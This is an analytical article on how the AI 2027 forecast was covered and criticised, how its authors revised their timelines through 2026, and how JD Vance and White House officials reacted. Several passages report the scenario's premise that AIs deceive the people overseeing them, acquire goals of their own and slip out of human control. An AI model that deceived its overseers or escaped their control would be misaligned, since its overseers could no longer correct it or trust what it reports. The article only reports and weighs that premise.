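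Kokotajlo had given a better answer earlier in the interview. He said METR and others had begun testing AIs on engineering problems that might take eight hours, with internet access and chips to run experiments on. Scores were rising every few months, and on that trend AIs would do such tasks reliably within a year or two. He conceded that the first AI to master these tests would probably still fall short of a superhuman coder, because the tasks are short and well defined. He gave a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by early 2028, about a year later than in the story, and said it might take until 2031. The full interview conveyed more of the authors' uncertainty than the *Times* coverage did.

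Lifland told Frazier that the reception had exceeded his expectations. He had written down forecasts in advance, and the number of views on Twitter was at around the 70th or 75th percentile of what he had predicted.

### The opinion pages in May

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *Times*, interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast, and the paper published a transcript on 15 May under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". But near the start of the interview, Kokotajlo volunteered that his guess was now "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat welcomed the "extra year of human civilization".

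Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, focused more on jobs, factories and government than on computing power. He accepted that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber but doubted that anyone could build millions of them quickly, given zoning, land and supply chains, and would have bet on five to ten years. Kokotajlo expected governments to set up special zones without red tape because they would fear losing to China. He also argued that five years would help little if the AIs spent them deceiving the people in charge. The disagreement then depends on whether anyone would notice the deception, which matters more to the scenario's two endings than how fast factories are built.

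Douthat also questioned how much power intelligence brings, arguing that an AI could sell Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency without being able to control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that each ability needs its own argument. American car plants took a couple of years to switch to making bombers in the Second World War, so he guessed that a superintelligence might switch them to making robots in six months. Asked about the happier ending, he said that the situation was "by default" incompatible with democracy, because whoever owned the AIs would no longer depend on ordinary people for wealth or soldiers. Roose had not reported any of this.

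Douthat said he had about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts" when he first read the scenario, then went back to thinking about tariffs, the new pope and his children. Six weeks later he invited its author onto his show. He also interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario.

On 16 May the *Times* ran an article headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), from the Neuro AI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, linked the two pieces and called them "radically contrastive".

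Kelsey Piper's article for Vox, *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), followed on 23 May. Some references date it to 3 April, but a headline about wide attention fits May much better. Piper began with the scenario's economics, in which a company builds an AI to train other AIs, pulls ahead of its competitors, and by 2026 is selling something that works like an employee. The article came from Future Perfect, a Vox newsletter about large global problems and efficient ways to solve them, so many of its readers were probably used to thinking about such risks.

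### Critics in print

Brian Chau attacked the scenario in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He called it the AI safety movement's "latest marketing project" and said AI 2027 promoted extreme outcomes as inevitable to justify heavy regulation. He argued mainly that research fields follow an S-curve, in which progress is quick at first, then slows as the easy discoveries run out. He thought AI had already begun to slow.

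In the newsletter From the New World, Chau admitted that he had thought the scenario deserved "derisive tweets" more than a formal rebuttal. Diminishing returns are a serious reason for doubt, but the takeoff forecast allows for them by estimating that humans alone would need a century to do the research. Chau did not discuss the point in dispute, which is whether automated researchers could get through that work faster than it becomes harder. He also quoted a series of alarmed questions about cyberwar and nuclear deterrence and mocked the authors for "just asking questions", although defence officials ask them in the story. He was more accurate about regulation. AI 2027 recommends no policies, but within weeks Kokotajlo and colleagues were considering some, and they said the outlines would not surprise anyone who had heard their podcasts.

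People who worry about AI for other reasons also criticized the scenario. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna spent an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, on what they called "an elaborate science fiction scenario". In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) objected to the claim that AGI is inevitable and accused its writers of hostility to China.

The most detailed criticism came in May from Gary Marcus, who had been shown a draft. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thought that the storytelling hid gaps in the argument. He complained that each new Agent is better than the last, but the text never properly explains how anyone builds it. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies produce. This works in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to make reliable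 training data about the effects of a 30% tariff. *AI 2027* partly shares this premise, since poor training in subjects where answers can't be checked helps to give Agent-4 the wrong goals, whereas Marcus expected the same problem to make the AI less capable.

Marcus also tried to calculate the scenario's probability. He assumed that it needs eight separate developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied those chances to get about four in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he chose for illustration and considered generous. At 50% each, the result would be 1 in 256, and at 80% each, about one in six. The developments are also not independent, since an AI that is very good at research makes other breakthroughs more likely. The authors agree that their exact story is improbable. Marcus's calculation is a good reason not to take the plot literally, but it is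 little help in estimating the chance that AI escapes human control by some other route.

In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* in August, Matteo Wong (2025) treated the scenario as one sign of a wider revival of fear about AI. He found it "at once fastidious and fan-fictional", and thought its "academic ornamentation" made it harder to dismiss than a brief open letter. He quoted the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who rejected the idea of self-improving models "that somehow attain consciousness". The point about consciousness does not apply to the scenario, which only needs its AIs to be good at research. Raji also argued that an AI in a hospital or school is dangerous because of its shortcomings, which a story about ever more capable systems can lead readers to overlook. Wong concluded that the best reason to listen to people like the scenario's writers was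 that very few people control the technology, with little public oversight.

### What survived the retelling

The longer pieces differ a good deal in what they passed on:

| Piece | Arrival of superhuman AI | Extinction | Odds or later dates | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, April | End of 2027 | One remark by Kokotajlo | 70% chance of catastrophe, but no odds for the dates | No mention |
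| Chau in City Journal, April | No date | Long quotation | None | No mention |
| Frazier and colleagues, April | 2027 | A general risk | Superhuman coder as likely as not by early 2028 | Kokotajlo recommends them |
| Douthat, May | 2027–28 | Discussed | Kokotajlo's guess is now 2028 | No mention |
| Marcus, May | 2027 | Long quotation | Forecasters' ranges, some reaching past 2050 | Praise for one |
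| Wong, August | By 2027 | Long quotation | Two authors have moved their dates later | A passing mention of appendices |

Marcus told his readers more about the authors' odds than the friendlier journalists did. He called the timelines forecast "thoughtful and interesting", reprinted its main graph, and pointed out that only one of the forecasters put the chance of a superhuman coder by 2027 as high as 50%. He used this against the scenario, but the authors also wanted people to know it. Interviews conveyed it better than articles because Kokotajlo could bring up the later date himself.

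Shorter retellings tended to keep only the year and the deaths. *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column in the Des Moines paper Cityview, attributed that prediction to a "credentialed forecast". The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* placed the catastrophe three years earlier than the scenario did and called the forecast "scary and vivid", words Marcus had used while arguing against it. By January 2026 the business magazine *Inc.* wrote, in a headline about the revised forecast, that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027.

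AI 2027 and its launch post included the caveats, but in places where a hurried journalist could miss them. The scenario's first footnote explains that it shows roughly its authors' most likely year and that their median is "somewhat longer". Alexander's launch post, which was read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The year was in the title and the killings were easy to quote, but journalists had to look for the odds.

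### Whether critics got a hearing

In late 2025, after the AI 2027 team had moved its dates, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the hosts of *All-In*, *Hard Fork*, Patel's podcast and Lex Fridman's had refused to let him give a rebuttal. He said they were "all in on AI 2027" and aired very little dissent. He also said *The New York Times* had lauded the scenario.

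Only Marcus and the hosts can know whether they turned him down, but his account of what they broadcast is wrong about Patel. Patel argued with the authors at the launch, and two weeks later he released Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), a three-hour conversation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who did not expect AGI before 2045 and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In June, Patel (2025) published his own doubts in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Erdil and Besiroglu were still optimistic about the technology, however. They ran a startup that aimed to automate all work, and they expected the economy to double every year or two. Patel's listeners heard a strong case for later dates, but not from someone who, like Marcus, thought the whole industry was overselling its technology.

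The complaint fits *Hard Fork* better, since the show listed no guest other than Kokotajlo for the episode. But one of its hosts had just published his own doubts in the *Times*, along with Farhadi's criticism, which hardly amounts to lauding the scenario. Marcus gave no examples from the other two podcasts. The BBC did include him in its film that August.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also publicised their critics' objections, linking to them in a spring roundup and answering many of them. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, had calculated that tariffs could make an advanced data centre 15–17% more expensive. Kokotajlo's team replied that the computation used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, it would make up for a 17% cost increase in about six weeks, so they were right that this cost alone would not matter much, though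 they admitted that a recession might.

The authors had more difficulty answering Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, who argued that investors would not keep paying for ever larger models unless companies sold the results widely, and that wide use would provoke a backlash and slow development. The authors thought private demonstrations could keep investors interested for the one year the scenario required, and pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without a product. One company's valuation is weak evidence that investors would finance the far larger data centres in the scenario. Max Harms, who liked the scenario, doubted that one American company would lead so clearly or that the Trump administration would make sensible decisions about AI. The authors conceded that many of Harms's points were good.

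A climate researcher had meanwhile suggested that work this alarming should go through tighter review, and Kokotajlo had defended the scenario by replying that Marcus had read a draft and liked it. Marcus remembers reading "a little piece", and writes that he liked AI 2027 at first because it drew attention to a real problem. Both accounts can be true, but liking part of a draft for its purpose doesn't mean endorsing its dates. The researcher also proposed publishing experts' comments next to the scenario, as people sometimes do with climate reports. Kokotajlo thought this was a good idea for future work. If the original site had included such comments, journalists who opened it would have seen a sceptic's view alongside the scenario.

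In 2026 Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, made the more modest claim that "doomsday noise" had drowned out calmer predictions. This is easier to defend, since Farhadi got one quotation in the *Times* while AI 2027's authors got hours of airtime, and a rebuttal in a newsletter reaches fewer people than a story in a national paper. But nobody has measured how much of the coverage went to each side, and a new scenario will usually get more attention than the replies to it.

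### Coverage in the second half of 2026

By the time critics of AI companies were responding to the disappointment over GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, journalists had begun to quote Kokotajlo on politics as well as forecasts. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete about an article for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes him complaining that "AI policy seems to be getting worse". This turn to politics became clearer in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published AI 2040, a scenario in which governments slow AI research and make AI companies more open.

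Frazier had Kokotajlo back on Lawfare to discuss AI 2040. In 2025 he had needed to recount the plot of AI 2027, but now he asked for a summary only for "those who were living under a rock", and much of the interest was in whether the new policy proposal could work. *The Washington Post*'s headline on AI 2040 contrasted Kokotajlo's earlier warning of extinction with the "better path" he now proposed, and no longer mentioned a year.

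## How the authors' revised dates changed the scenario's standing

AI 2027's authors moved their estimates later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. By late November 2026, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would automate all of AI research in 2027, the year in the title. In the meantime, Marcus had declared the scenario officially postponed, and several national newspapers had reported that its lead author had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity.

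### What each date refers to

The estimates are easy to confuse because they concern different milestones. The first milestone in the story is the superhuman coder, but since December 2025 the team has forecast an easier one, the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Automating AI research is a further step that covers the whole research process, not just the programming. In the team's forecasts, AGI means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The last milestone is superintelligence, and Lifland explained on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human.

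| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, median 2028 | Median 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Median around 2030 | Median 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 | Median January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
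| August 2026 | All milestones | Little change, slightly earlier | Little change, slightly earlier |
| September 2026 | All of AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | All of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | – |

### The move to later dates

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had slipped to the end of 2029 by August 2025, according to the record the AI Futures Project later published. Lifland had moved his to 2033 in July, partly because of new evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down and partly because the team had corrected mistakes that were in its timelines model from the start. Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal helped with the corrections. Lifland told Filan that both had made useful points about the model, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

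In November, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 at publication and were now a bit later still. His own estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Marcus treated this as a retraction. He wrote that AI 2027's co-creator had postponed it, and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained too. Marcus was narrowly right about the decade, since a median around 2030 makes arrival before 2030 slightly less likely than not. But he also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Kokotajlo had not conceded that. Early in 2026, Lifland believed that Kokotajlo still saw a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Marcus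 also argued that the country had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a myth, but a two-year change in one forecaster's median gives that claim very little support.

On 22 November the authors added their note on modes and medians to the website "to prevent misunderstandings". They described their medians only as "somewhat longer" than 2027, without saying how much longer, and linked to a lesson on right-skewed histograms.

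AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 31 December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Their personal estimates moved less than the model's. In April 2025 the old model's estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland distrusted the model enough to choose 2030. Some of the apparent delay therefore brought the model closer to what he already thought.

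### How newspapers reported the delay

The new model became news in the first weeks of January 2026. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *The Independent*, *The Washington Post*, the *Daily Mirror* and *Inc.* also covered the change. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a list of mistakes in this coverage, accusing *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Mirror* of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. Every outlet except *Inc.* had also compared the original most likely year with a date from the new model and attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was showing results for Lifland's assumptions at the time.

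This seems to be the source of the year 2034, which several articles gave as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, less than the seven-year delay suggested by comparing 2034 with 2027. Lifland told Filan that their most likely years had moved even less, to about 2028 or 2029. The team admitted that the comparison was "tricky" and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

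Lifland's medians for the automated coder and AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. The figures differ because both forecasts include some chance of very late arrival, so even a careful journalist could have misjudged the gap by subtracting one median from the other.

*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, a 2026 article in *Inc.*, opens by wrongly claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario's race ending, the deaths come three years later.

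Trade publications were more accurate. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), Madeline Clarke wrote that the authors were "backpedaling", but also that 2027 had never been a certainty. She called it a "central estimate", a term that fits a median better than a mode. She also quoted Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, who thought the scenario would require AI with far more practical skills and that society's inertia would slow everything down. His objections gave readers a reason to doubt the scenario apart from its authors' change of mind. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, gave the same dates and the same aside about OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both publications were probably reworking a common story, which would explain how the 2034 date spread so quickly.

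### Back towards 2027

By spring 2026, the estimates had started to move back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", also moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier.

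The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The forecasters had thought it was doubling every 5.5 months, but new results persuaded Kokotajlo that four months was closer, and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he decided that one year would be enough. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so the lower requirement accounts for about a third of the change in his date. He based that part of the change on his impression of a single model, not on measurements like those behind the faster doubling.

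By August the team had two more ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the AI Futures Project preferred, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the amount above 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

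The result depends heavily on the starting value for uplift, which researchers dispute. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey. With that value and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder arrives around September 2027. METR's study of programmers had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With 1.04, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because he chose each method's inputs, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the choices, although it had tried not to look at the results first.

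The team also compared events with the story and judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered a pace of 60%, which would delay it to early 2028.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Less than two months later, on 27 November, he spoke with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He had returned to roughly the scenario's own date for this milestone, since its superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027.

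Erdil disagreed mainly about what would happen next. Kokotajlo thought automated researchers would probably make progress much faster even with a fixed supply of chips, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil saw only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In April 2025 he had not expected AGI before 2045, so his dates also seem to have moved earlier since the scenario came out, though the two milestones may not be identical.

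Even Patel, who knew the subject well, made Kokotajlo sound more certain than he was. Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expected people to lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially, but didn't think everyone would probably be dead that soon. Patel's written introduction says that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year", but in the opening exchange Kokotajlo gave only slightly better than even odds that research would be automated in 2027, and some chance that progress would not speed up much afterwards.

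The return to earlier dates does not seem to have received as much attention as the delay, though the size of the difference is uncertain without a count of the articles about each change. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), on the small website AI Productivity, accurately reported the April update, including both forecasters' dates and the definition of an automated coder. Readers of the team's own blog were interested in both changes, and the December model has 188 likes there and the April update 165. The January post correcting the newspapers has only 65. The delay of a predicted catastrophe is easier to put in a headline than an earlier date for automated programming. Casual news readers may still think that the authors have given up on 2027.

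### The year in the title

Critics of the title argue that most people will remember the year and never see a footnote about medians. Some people who themselves fear superintelligence thought the authors were gaining attention but losing credibility, and that if 2027 passed uneventfully, everyone who warns about AI would suffer for it. Defenders replied that people who believe AGI may be close should say so loudly, so that others have time to prepare and events can prove them wrong.

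AI 2027's original wording gives readers reason to treat its dates as a forecast, though it did not promise AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario "our best guess" and hoped that, by "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions", they would let people judge years later who had been right. But they also began with a prediction about "the next decade" and described the story as "one of many possible futures".

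"Best guess" is the most misleading of these phrases. It could mean the most likely year or the year the authors expected, and those were different. Alexander's "80th percentile" description on Astral Codex Ten fits the first meaning but not the second. Few readers would expect someone's best guess to be a year they thought was probably too early. A sentence on the opening screen giving Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031 would have prevented most of the confusion.

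Kokotajlo says he explained his later median to Roose before the *Times* article appeared, and didn't expect people to make so much of the difference. The dates drew more attention than the team had anticipated, and Lifland conceded to Filan that the name was "a contributing factor." He didn't entirely regret it, because he thought many people had correctly concluded that AGI could come soon. The name was also short and easy to pass on, and the scenario might have reached fewer people with a vaguer one.

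The team had considered other titles. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post, and in hindsight he thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. The web address for that option also included the year. When a reader later suggested renaming the scenario, he thought this would be a burdensome way to repeat something the authors had said since the beginning, though he did not rule it out. He preferred to publish further scenarios with other dates.

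The authors also argue that forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes. Their record supports them. They have published their medians going back years before AI 2027, and the earlier changes were much larger. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, while Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Since the scenario was published, they have moved their estimates in both directions and explained why. Marcus's word "postponed" describes one of these changes fairly well, but it fits a scheduled event better than a probability estimate.

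The updates are still hard for an outsider to check. The team has replaced the superhuman coder with an easier milestone and rebuilt its model. In August 2026 it also decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about this before, and that some forecasters had made a different assumption from the one its documents implied. If governments intervene and AGI arrives late, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, but anyone who took the published year as a real-world prediction will think the forecast was wrong.

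## What Vance and White House officials said about it

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read AI 2027. He mentioned reading it, though not by name, in a podcast interview in May 2025, about seven weeks after it was published. Later accounts have treated that one remark as important. His colleagues in the Trump administration spent 2025 dismissing fears of runaway AI. They took some dangers more seriously in 2026, but a new model from Anthropic contributed far more to that change than any forecast did.

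### The interview in Rome

Ross Douthat interviewed Vance at the US Embassy to the Vatican the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). They spent most of the hour on immigration, the courts and trade. AI came up towards the end, because the new pope had said he was thinking about it and because Vance was one of the administration's leading voices on it.

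Douthat asked how likely it was that AI would transform the economy while Trump and Vance were in office. He then mentioned that "the last guest on this podcast" had been predicting imminent doom, and asked how much Vance worried about AI's downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale" but in culture and daily life. This wording steered Vance away from discussing extinction.

Vance was fairly relaxed about AI's effect on the economy. He said new technology usually makes workers more productive rather than replacing them, and that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. Truck drivers, he suggested, might get more sleep and handle only the last miles of a delivery. Douthat pointed out that this implied slower change than others were predicting, and Vance agreed. Vance had read AI 2027, in which AI automates programming within two years, but he did not expect change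 to come anywhere near that fast.

Vance worried more about AI's effects on other parts of life. He said young people were dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would come to prefer chatbots built to give them "a dopamine rush". He also imagined AI-driven interference in space disabling communications, and a world without cybersecurity in which nobody's bank account was safe. He said all this worried him, and that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to the podcast. Douthat told him that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist.

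In the transcript, Vance mentioned his worry about AI next to his reading of AI 2027, but he did not say that one had caused the other. Of the dangers he listed, only the collapse of cybersecurity is close to the scenario's main concerns, and none involves an AI escaping its makers' control.

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that the People's Republic of China (PRC) might not pause too, leaving Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

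The Oversight Committee faces nearly the same question over Agent-4. Vance gave the main argument for continuing, without saying that he would continue. He feared a powerful AI that serves Beijing, whereas in the scenario the Chinese AI betrays Beijing because nobody there has worked out how to control it either. An official who expects AI to obey whoever builds it will see losing the race as the worst outcome, but one who accepts the scenario's view of misalignment has to consider that winning could be just as bad. Vance's phrase suggests that he expects AI to obey its builder, though one unscripted sentence is weak evidence.

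He ended by saying that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Church would. He returned to the subject a year later, when he praised what he had read of Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, in which the pope warned of "new forms of slavery" (*Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*, news report, May 2026).

*Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an article in the American politics newsletter Slow Boring, accused Vance of "sins" in this conversation that its author associated more with people in the technology industry, who in the author's experience don't understand economics or public policy very well. Vance did say little about policy in his answer about a pause. He identified the obstacle but didn't say what the government might do to remove it, such as negotiating with China or finding ways to check whether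 China had paused too.

### What later accounts added

Vance named neither AI 2027 nor Kokotajlo, but there is little doubt that he meant the scenario. The *Times* had published Kokotajlo's interview only days earlier, and Douthat had introduced him there as having written "a dramatic forecast". It is unknown how much of AI 2027 Vance read, and he did not mention its two endings or its supplements.

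Axios' *First look* (2026), an article on the AI Futures Project's later scenario, states simply that Vance read AI 2027, which is accurate. Other versions go further:

| Claim | What Vance said in Rome |
|---|---|
| He read AI 2027 | Yes, though he called it "the paper of the guy that you had on" |
| He name-checked it | He gave neither its title nor its author's name |
| It made him worried about AI | He was worried about AI, but did not say the scenario was the reason |
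| He was open to a pause | He did not know whether the US could take one |
| He used its warnings in talks on international coordination | Nothing about any such talks |

Marcus's word "name-checked" is a small exaggeration. The claim about international coordination is more serious, because it implies that Vance's private reading affected diplomacy. The interview doesn't support it. Vance had met the pope that day, and he told Douthat that they had talked about technology and young people's relationships, as well as migration, family policy and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. He mentioned China as a reason why a pause might fail, not as a government he was trying to persuade. No participant in any such coordination talks seems to have described them publicly, so the claim should not count as evidence of the scenario's influence.

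Readers who saw only Douthat's written excerpt of the interview may also have missed what Vance said about "the paper." The excerpt, which The Nightly republished in Australia, is about immigration and leaves out AI. Readers needed the full transcript or the recording to check his remarks.

In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vance warned at an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, as Fortune (2025) reported, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In Rome in May, he took a question about a pause seriously. The comparison is rough, because in Paris he was rebuking European governments, while in Rome he was answering a fellow Catholic conservative who had asked him to reflect. Even if his view had changed, three months of other reading and briefings could explain it.

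Vance's remarks to Glenn Beck, who had also interviewed Kokotajlo, suggest that competition with China mattered most to him. According to The Blaze, Vance told Beck that the United States was 12 months to two years ahead of China in chips, infrastructure and engineers, and might never regain its edge if China caught up. He worried about AI that would help China design weapons and aim missiles. A reader with these concerns would find much in AI 2027 to confirm them.

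### Dean Ball and the other possible readers

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, saw the scenario before it was published. Kokotajlo said in a reply that Ball and Marcus had both liked a draft. He thought Ball's approval was notable because Ball was closer to the accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly, and had expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. This secondhand account of Ball's opinion calls for caution, because Marcus later remembered his own approval as much more limited.

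Ball read the draft as a private citizen. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025, about two weeks after the scenario came out, and stayed for four months. MeriTalk, which covers technology in government, reported that he played a large role in developing the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. His departure was announced on 11 August. In June 2026 he told Axios he was joining OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer, to lead a team working on its policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government.

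If AI 2027 influenced policy, it more plausibly did so through Ball than through Vance, because Ball helped write the government's AI plan. But the plan's main message is hard to connect with AI 2027's warning. Its web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, opens with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. If the draft influenced Ball's work, it did not produce a policy of slowing down AI development.

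No other senior official in the executive branch seems to have said on the record that they had read the scenario. Marcus believed its influence was wide anyway. He thought the White House took its cues from podcasts such as *All-In* and Patel's, and that many of the scenario's talking points had "resonated in Washington's talking points". He named no official who had adopted one. Some of the overlap is easy to explain without the scenario, since American politicians had talked about a technological race with China for years. *All-In*, the podcast closest to the White House, is also evidence against Marcus's view, because one of its hosts, Trump's special adviser on AI, David Sacks, had little patience with predictions of catastrophe.

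### Sacks and Krishnan

Sacks had already complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to win favourable regulation. Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office where Ball worked, objected that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong".

Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes most of his reasons. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, he argued, so none held all the power. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Specialised products would probably capture much of the value that people had expected to go to a single superintelligence. AI models were also still "at zero" at setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them and check the results.

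These passages contradict AI 2027 on two points, though they do not name it. In the scenario, one company gets well ahead of its rivals, and an AI develops goals of its own. But Sacks was describing August 2025, when the scenario's AIs are still clumsy assistants and its leading company has only a modest advantage. The gap widens because AI starts to do the research in 2027. Close competition in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence against the scenario. A better test would be whether companies that use AI heavily in their research pull away from those that don't. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the situation could change.

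Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, complained publicly about AI 2027 in November 2025, after Kokotajlo wrote that progress was slower than in the scenario. Marcus wrote that Krishnan was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods".

The complaint suggests that officials gave the scenario some weight, since people rarely feel cheated by a forecast they ignored. But the phrase is Marcus's, and he was arguing that national policy had been built on a fantasy. It does not establish that Krishnan had read the scenario, believed its dates or recommended anything because of them. It is also difficult to see which of the administration's actions the scenario could have influenced. Trump had revoked President Biden's safety-testing order on the first day of his term, more than two months before the scenario was published. Krishnan went on to work on a national framework for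 regulating AI and left the White House in 2026 without giving a reason, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### A warning about AI or about China

A government could take AI 2027 seriously and still speed up, because the story supports two different policies. Readers who focus on the committee's vote will want to slow down, since carrying on leads to extinction and a pause of a few months prevents it. Others will focus on China, which steals an American model and is two months behind, and on the hopeful ending, in which the United States prevails because it has far more computing power. They will want to guard American models, keep advanced chips away from China and stay as far ahead as possible.

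The two policies overlap, since the American lead makes a pause feasible in the story, but they use that lead differently. A government that intends to pause has to stop while it is still ahead and give up some of its advantage to make its AI safe, while one that only wants to win has no obvious point at which to stop. AI 2027 describes the consequences of not stopping, but much of its suspense also comes from spies and an arms race, and a busy official may remember those better than the explanation of how training gave Agent-4 the wrong goals. The worry is that officials who remember mainly the rivalry will race harder and make the scenario's worse ending more likely.

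Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated some of this. In a footnote, they say that they are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that they hope the events they depict never happen. This makes their intent clear but has little bearing on how a vice president reads the scenario.

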